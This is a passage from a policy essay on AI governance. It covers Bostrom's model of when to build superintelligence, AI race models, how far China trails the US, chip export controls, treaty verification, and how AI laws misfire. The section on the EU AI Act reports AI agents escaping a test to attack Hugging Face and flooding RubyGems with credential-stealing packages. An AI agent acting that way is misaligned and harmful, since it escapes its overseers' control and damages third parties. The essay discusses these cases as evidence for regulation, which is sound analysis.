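Gan counts the services that customers lose, but a delay could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it could, a year's delay would mean up to 62 million preventable deaths.

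Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of disaster is *x*, building superintelligence raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

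The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent. A higher average lifespan also doesn't make the gamble acceptable. At a 96 per cent risk, everyone would very probably die, and the average rises only because people would live so long in the remaining 4 per cent of cases.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. The best delay is usually less than ten years and often zero. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when research is fairly slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly run pauses could do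 more harm than good.

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this an argument for accelerating AI and finds it abhorrent. That description fits the 97 per cent result better than the rest of the paper, because Bostrom's method can also support a slowdown. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies that about 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real figure is below 1 per cent, which makes delay easier to justify. Even at 2.5 per cent, if the risk from AI is 75 per cent, a year's delay raises life expectancy if it reduces the risk to below about 74.4 per cent. Gan's policy reduces it to 8 per cent. If the risk is only 5 per cent, a year's delay has to cut it almost in half, to below about 2.7 per cent. People who accept Bostrom's method can therefore still disagree about slowing down, depending on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they think safety research helps.

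Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution, since extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a few years' delay would harm them very little. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left this perspective for later work and that the paper also omits other important factors.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects less to slowing AI than to letting Amodei decide how. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

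Karpf doubts in particular that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. An evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the people at the next desk would eventually apply to join them. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

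Karpf is right that a voluntary limit is weak, since Anthropic set its own 14-day wait and can drop it. But he wrote before the November essay, in which Amodei asks for a law and an agency with the power to lengthen the wait. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably ask for the opposite. A mandatory wait would also restrict whoever had the most capable new model, which is now often Anthropic.

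Karpf would rather have regulators such as the FTC enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. That would make carelessness more expensive, but courts usually act after the harm, and no fine could reverse a loss of control. His objection is more useful for designing the limits. The government could set the length of the wait itself, charge every frontier company a fee and employ the evaluators directly, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does with its examiners at American banks. It would also have to pay them enough that they didn't leave for the companies they inspect.

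## Restraint when rivals keep going

A government can make every AI company within its borders accept evaluators and a waiting period, but it can't do this to companies abroad. A company that slows down on its own can't bind anyone else. Critics therefore argue that restraint lets a less careful rival take the lead. Restraint would backfire in this way only if a rival kept going, was close enough to take the lead, and was reckless enough to add more danger than the restraint removed.

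### Why racers take risks

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

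Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1 and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the cut also adds half a point to the chance that the team causes a disaster. At full safety the gain and loss cancel out, so both teams stay there. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the same cut adds only 0.2 points of disaster risk, which makes it worthwhile. The teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.4, when winning is worth too little to justify more risk.

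The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, all with µ at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing more raises the risk because teams in a close race find out that it is close. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead can be completely safe. This supports the critics' fear that restraint could shrink a careful leader's margin and push it into taking more risks later.

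The result also seems to count against inspections, which reveal how capable each side is, but it comes from a model in which the teams have no way to make an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden.

### Near and distant prizes

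Whether a safety rule helps can depend on how close the race is to its end. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams earn a little in every round and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe teams move faster, for example at 1.5 times the speed, but may lose everything. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

If the prize is near, it outweighs everything else. Teams that all work unsafely reach it 1.5 times as fast, so as a group they benefit from working safely only if the risk of losing everything is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. But an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe work stays common until the risk reaches 78 per cent. A safety rule helps when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. At lower risks, the delay caused by the rule outweighs the losses it prevents, and at higher risks teams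 work safely without it.

If the prize is far away, income from ordinary products matters more. In one example, the risk is 40 per cent, two teams share a market worth 4 a round, safety costs each team 1, and nobody checks for unsafe work.

| | Everyone works safely | Everyone works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Near prize** (safe work = 1) | 1 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 |
| **Distant prize** (income per round) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |

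The same rule therefore makes the teams better off in the first case and worse off in the second. This comparison counts only the teams' own losses, which is reasonable for a product that fails and ruins its maker. If a disaster would also kill outsiders, the rule could be justified even when the prize is distant.

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes a later finding that companies can reach good outcomes through voluntary safety agreements, with penalties only for signatories that break them. This avoids overregulation, but a reckless company could decline to sign.

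### When one company slows down

Gan estimates what one company's restraint would achieve in a scenario with three equally careful companies and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner and a better chance at the commercial prize. All three put half their compute into capability research.

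If one of them cuts that share almost to zero, the other two also slow down, cutting theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If all three had to make the same cut, the risk would fall to 6 per cent. One company's restraint reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as a common rule would, but it doesn't backfire. Rivals might speed up in response to a small cut if the prize were less than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins. Because the companies in the model are identical, it can't be used to test the fear that a less careful company would take the place of one that holds back.

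It does agree with Armstrong and colleagues that more racers usually mean more danger. With two companies the risk is 53 per cent, and with four it is 81 per cent. This matters for China because the United States has three leading AI companies while China has a changing group of dozens, as Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

### How far China trails

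Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

Other measures make the race look closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the performance gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

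These figures are compatible, because a small difference in test scores can take many months to close. The choice of tests matters too. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 tests. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

Four to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in released models. The real lead may be longer, since Anthropic has held back its newest models.

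### How much China depends on American progress

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, although it is only four to eight months behind. Catching up would take longer than the current lag because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Chinese companies learn from American algorithms, train their own models on the answers of American ones (distillation), and may also steal models.

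In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long China would take to catch up if American companies stopped. Suppose China starts 29 points behind and is gaining 4.9 points a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from copying. It would draw level after 12 months. At a constant speed it would take six, but copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap shrinks. After six months, China would still be about 9 points behind, and copying would add only 1.2 points a month.

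In this example, copying accounts for 80 per cent of China's progress. Nobody has measured that share; Gan calculated it from the AI Futures Project's two estimates. It would be 94 per cent if the lag were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight. Some direct evidence of copying comes from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But Anthropic is a competitor, and its accusation doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the copying.

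Gan then tests several forms of American restraint while China continues at full speed. The results depend on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes, for example because its AI can protect everyone, or lasts until both finish.

| What American companies do | Global risk if the danger ends with the first to finish | Global risk if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
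| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Use 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Obey a monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |

If the danger ends once one side finishes, an early pause helps a great deal, but the last two rules backfire because they cause most of their delay near the end. That lets China catch up when the models are most dangerous, so the critics are right about some kinds of restraint. The early pause also has to end within 12 months, or China takes the lead.

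The second column is much less encouraging, but if China adopted half of what American safety researchers learned, the risk after a 12-month pause would fall from 94 to 47 per cent. American companies could encourage this by publishing their safety research, as long as it didn't reveal how to build stronger models.

Gan assumes that China learns about safety half as fast as the United States. The evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is mixed. China regulates generative AI, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions a draft Chinese law that would require closer scrutiny of models above a compute threshold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. However, Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, and a company can't withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its users.

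### Export controls on chips

The United States can try to slow China instead of slowing down itself. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to Chinese buyers of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The government's stated aim was to limit China's military use of AI, but people who worry about AI catastrophe often support the controls because they think a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful.

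The controls seem to have limited China's access to compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, and that money had never been an issue. In June 2025, the American official in charge of the controls told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Bloomberg Intelligence says American companies have plentiful chips, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance.

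Nobody knows by how many months this has slowed progress. The first version of the controls had a serious loophole, because Nvidia designed a slightly weaker chip, the H800, that it could still sell. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the inexpensive model that surprised people around the world. The United States banned the H800 in October 2023. In December 2025, however, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

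In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, sooner than many American experts had expected. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips. American export controls probably strengthened this push for self-reliance, but China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since 2014. A critic who says the controls backfired would need evidence that China now has more compute than it would have if it had been free to buy American chips. China's chip shortage suggests that it has less, though this could change if Chinese factories catch up.

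The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling weakens export controls without reversing their effect. It also means that inspectors for a future treaty would not know where those chips were.

Hostility between the United States and China didn't prevent all cooperation. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its export controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. Only weeks earlier, the two countries' presidents had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

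In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity could outweigh the safety benefit of a longer lead. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If controls widen the lead to 0.5 but double enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50 per cent.

Better security might be a less provocative way to stay ahead. In Gan's model, halving the growth of China's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the time China needs to catch up, while halving its rate of copying adds 2.9. This comparison depends on an uncertain estimate of how much China copies. A longer lead also reduces the danger only if American companies use it to be careful, and so far they have mostly used it to move faster.

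### Hidden laboratories

A ban can also lead people to continue the work in secret. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Similarly, no outside evaluator could examine the work of a hidden AI laboratory, and its staff would find it hard to warn anyone.

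The largest AI projects are difficult to hide. Belfield expects that by 2030 a leading training run could need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Smaller projects are easier to hide and could still make progress during a pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a hidden laboratory with 1 per cent of a leading company's compute would move at a tenth of its speed. In a five-year pause, the laboratory could make as much progress as the company would normally make in six months, which is roughly the American lead.

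Countries might instead deter secret projects by threatening to sabotage them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt, warns that such a standoff is stable only while countries can see and reach one another's projects, and that actual sabotage could escalate. The threat is therefore least useful against a well-hidden laboratory.

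### What a verified agreement would need

In the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, the United States and China pause in 2035 and start again in 2040. Each declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and companies train models only in data centres the inspectors audit. Belfield would add a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique ID, and random checks of the chips' locations. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for a secret training run.

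To encourage countries to join, Belfield would let them import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules. This would build on existing export controls, but the offer will lose its appeal if China learns to make equally good chips.

Inspectors also have to find cheating while the other country can still respond. Gan models this with invented values for each outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without being stopped. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter cheating, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

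Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to catch up. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

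Racing is worth 1, so after about 19 months the agreement is no longer worth more than racing. It would last almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much, but could never start if they cost twice as much. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, and inspectors could verify it, the agreement would last about 25 months. Each of these periods is shorter than the AI Futures Project's five-year pause.

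The exact dates mean little because they follow from the invented values, but the model shows several obstacles to cooperation. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated would escape detection about two times in three. To catch 90 per cent of cheating, inspectors would have to work about six times as intensively from the start. That would cost 5.2 at Gan's prices, while the total gain from cooperation is only 1.5.

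The threat to restart must also be believable. If governments thought a race carried the 80 per cent risk in Gan's scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race. Its threat would therefore deter nobody until about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous.

A narrower gap between the countries also makes an agreement harder. If the follower were six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would be possible only with cheaper inspections. This is a reason to negotiate before China's chip supply improves.

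In the model, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks during a pause only because compute keeps growing. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the follower would need at least 12 months to catch up, however long the pause lasted. Inspectors would then have to look for new chips as well as secret training runs. Better methods discovered in secret could still shorten the catch-up time.

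## Laws that miss their target or outlast their purpose

An agreement between the United States and China would depend on each country having laws that bind its own companies. Such laws can backfire in at least five ways:

1. The law relies on a measurement that stops tracking the danger.
2. Legislators write the law for a technology that soon changes.
3. Complying costs small companies far more, for their size, than large ones.
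4. The companies that the law regulates gain influence over the regulator.
5. Officials use the law against companies they dislike.

Even a law that does nothing can backfire if politicians think it has dealt with a danger and stop working on it.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Nobody can yet measure directly how dangerous a model is, so legislators need a proxy. Most have chosen training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses a "systemic risk". About a dozen developers have passed that level, according to inno3's *Open source and AI*.

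Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this proxy began to fail almost at once. In September 2024, the month of SB 1047's veto, OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which reason at length before answering. Such models do better the longer they reason, and that computation happens after training. o1-mini outperformed many leading models in programming and mathematics, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train.

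Over time, a fixed compute threshold starts to miss capable models and catch less advanced ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. Matching a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years and 4 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let ordinary companies pass the threshold with models nowhere near the frontier, and regulators would waste time on them.

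Even counting the calculations is difficult. Developers often restart failed training runs, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. A law has to specify whether to count the calculations used for each. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen if a developer uses a regulated model to invent a better training method, then uses that method to train a powerful model with very little compute. Automated AI research could soon make this a practical problem.

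They propose regulating large AI developers instead of individual models. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or compute. The table compares this with SB 1047, which also required the training compute to cost more than $100 million.

| Situation | SB 1047 | Rule for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| A large company trains a small but dangerous model | Doesn't apply | Applies |
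| A large company trains a huge model and never releases it | Applies | Applies |
| A little-known company trains a dangerous model cheaply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| A large company spends heavily on harmless AI | Doesn't apply, unless a model passes the threshold | Applies |

A company-based rule can also address dangers that aren't specific to one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems. Its main weakness, shown in the third row, is that if training keeps getting cheaper, small companies will eventually be able to build models that only large ones can build now.

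These flaws didn't make SB 1047 worse than no law. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the attorney general sue those whose carelessness caused such harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the following years would probably still pass its threshold. Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That could have happened, but legislators could have lowered or replaced the threshold once o1-mini showed the problem.

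### Laws written for yesterday's technology

In the early 1990s, American record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of music. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required manufacturers to prevent their recorders from making copies of copies and to pay a levy on recorders and blank tapes. The Act did not cover general-purpose computers, which people were using to copy music within a few years. In 1999, a federal appeals court decided that it did not cover a portable MP3 player either. Winter and Bullock use the Act to argue that governments are bad at anticipating technology. It is a better example of a law that did very little than of one that backfired.

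On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters images, sound and text. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, says these rules became obsolete strikingly fast, because China had new rules on generative AI in force by August 2023.

But this mistake did little harm. The Chinese regulator took less than nine months to replace the parts that no longer worked. The first attempt's requirement that companies label synthetic content remains useful, and the EU began to require the same in August 2026.

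The EU itself has found it much harder to revise its rules. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it meant to regulate AI systems by their purpose, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. ChatGPT has no single purpose, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the law in 2024.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that an incident counts if it leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the definition, read literally, would exclude the attack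 on Hugging Face.

The Commission says in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches count as well, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

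### Europe's delays

The rules that legislators added last have taken effect first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes rules for AI systems with specific purposes |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act, with added rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
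| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and education, 16 months late |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices, a year late |

The EU agreed to the two delays in July 2026, shortly before the first of these duties were due to begin. Companies had worried about that date because they still lacked technical standards explaining how to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Enforcing the duties without standards would have left companies to guess what the law required, so the delays were defensible.

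The Commission wanted the duties to begin only once it had confirmed that the standards were ready. But Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to change the law again or enforce it without them.

The delay also gives companies a reason to rush high-risk systems onto the market before the new date in December 2027 and avoid redesigning them afterwards, even when a redesign would make them safer. If a company lawfully sells a system before that date, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If many companies respond this way, this part of the law could backfire for several years.

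### Whether the AI Act covers accidents in testing

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Within weeks, the Office faced a case that lawmakers had not planned for.

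Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* quotes the Act as saying that it "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom. They also assumed that a product could do little harm to the public before its release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU won't police tests, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the European market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions.

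The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models from the start of the main training run. On this view, a company that lets its agents escape may already have broken the law by assessing the risks badly. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations made much the same argument to Bloomberg.

Some lawyers reconcile this duty with the exemption by arguing that a model intended for the European market must comply throughout its development, although the EU can enforce the rules only after release. This reading fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that led it. However, agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI considers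 Sol the more natural basis for requiring a report on the whole incident, including the internal model's part in it.

If OpenAI had released Sol a few weeks later, the attack would have done the same damage, but the EU's legal case would have been much weaker. The exemption could encourage companies to keep their most dangerous models off the market, where the Commission has less power over them. Apollo Research argues that the Act already applies once a company uses a model internally. Courts have not settled the question, and the argument wouldn't clearly cover a test run before that use.

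Product recalls are also a weak remedy for this kind of accident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can shut down the model involved and carry on with a different one. He suggests that regulators could require companies to restrict their models' internet access until they fix the safety problems.

Still, the Act has given Europe powers that the United States mostly lacks. The Commission can demand documents and fine companies that break the rules, and it could do so within weeks of the first major incident because the law already existed. Legislators can also rewrite the Act's exemptions faster than they could create an enforcement agency.

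### Costs for small companies

Many compliance costs are about the same for every company. If a legal review costs $500,000, a start-up with $2 million in revenue spends a quarter of it on the review, while a company with $10 billion spends 0.005 per cent. A law that drives out small competitors can leave the market to a few large companies and make society more dependent on them.

The best evidence of such effects comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

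Many of the lost apps would have had few users. But nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so when fewer are launched, some that would have become popular are lost too. Using a statistical model of the market, the researchers estimated that in the long run the law reduced both the use of apps and their total benefit to users by about a third.

The study's strength is that it covers many apps over several years, including the period before the law. Its main weakness is that it has no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison, because developers offered most apps worldwide. The result therefore depends heavily on the timing of the changes. The study also leaves out the value of better privacy, and some of the apps that disappeared may have misused people's data.

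For AI, the study is most relevant to the high-risk rules, which will apply to many small companies that make software for schools, employers and banks. If each product needs its own paperwork, fewer companies will try making new products. The EU has tried to reduce this burden by extending simpler documentation and lower maximum fines from small companies to some medium-sized ones.

The study is much weaker evidence about rules for frontier models. The app market had millions of products because an app can cost very little to make, whereas a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A $5 million safety assessment would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $500 million model. The price of chips keeps far more companies out of the frontier market than any current safety law does, and New York's RAISE Act exempts developers with revenue below $500 million.

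### Companies that steer their regulator

Regulators often depend on companies for information and expertise. Each company also has a lot to gain from a favourable decision, while the people that decision might harm are scattered and rarely organise. A regulator may therefore come to protect the companies it oversees.

From 1938 until Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to enter the market for scheduled domestic flights and approved none. An AI regulator that could refuse licences might protect today's leading developers from new competitors in the same way.

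A paper on LawAI's site, *AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, favors strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes however careful it was. Legislators would not need to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, and companies would find courts harder to influence than an agency. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest harms.

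Airlines also provide the best reply to this objection. The agency that certified aircraft as safe was separate from the board that limited competition. Congress abolished the board and kept the safety agency, and flying continued to get much safer. But a safety regulator can be captured too. The agency let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI regulator would need enough experts of its own to check what companies told it.

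Europe has had some success in limiting companies' influence. Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Meta's refusal suggests that the experts didn't simply write what the largest companies wanted.

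### Officials who punish companies

A broad law can be dangerous when officials with a grudge apply it. In early 2026, the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March, the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

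The department relied on a 2018 law that Congress had passed with foreign espionage in mind. According to LawAI, the Senate's report on the bill cited the Russian security company Kaspersky and the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE as examples of the threat. But the law covers any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of three judges on a federal appeals panel upheld the department's decision, even though they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They read "manipulate" so broadly that nearly any deliberate design choice could qualify. In a related case, a judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the panel's decision.

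This is a strong reason to define a regulator's powers narrowly, but a much weaker reason to have no AI law, because the government punished Anthropic without one. Officials who want to pressure a company can often find an old, vaguely worded law to use. A new law could leave companies better protected than they are now if it listed the permitted grounds for action, required evidence from independent testers and allowed a quick appeal.

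### Laws that worked

Failed laws are easy to list, but such a list doesn't show how often laws fail. Some of the most successful laws also restricted profitable technologies despite strong industry opposition.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the United States started to phase it out in the 1970s. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent, mostly because of the change to petrol, although manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans. Even small amounts of lead damage children's brains, so the main complaint about the phase-out is that it came half a century late.

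The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. At first it required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals. It also set up panels of experts to review the evidence regularly, and let member countries tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of these chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

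Lead and ozone-destroying chemicals cause harm themselves, so inspectors enforcing both laws could measure the danger directly, whereas AI regulators have to rely on proxies. Companies could also develop substitutes for these substances, but nobody has a safe substitute for a highly capable AI. Even so, the ozone treaty began with incomplete evidence and limits that proved too weak, and it succeeded because countries could correct it.

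Critics of early laws also need to consider what governments might do later without them. Winter and Bullock, who oppose strict rules now, warn that an unprepared government could later regulate harshly and incompetently. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later used one of its sections to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. If a moderate AI law makes such a reaction less likely, it could be worth having even if its threshold is mediocre.

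### Laws that legislators can correct

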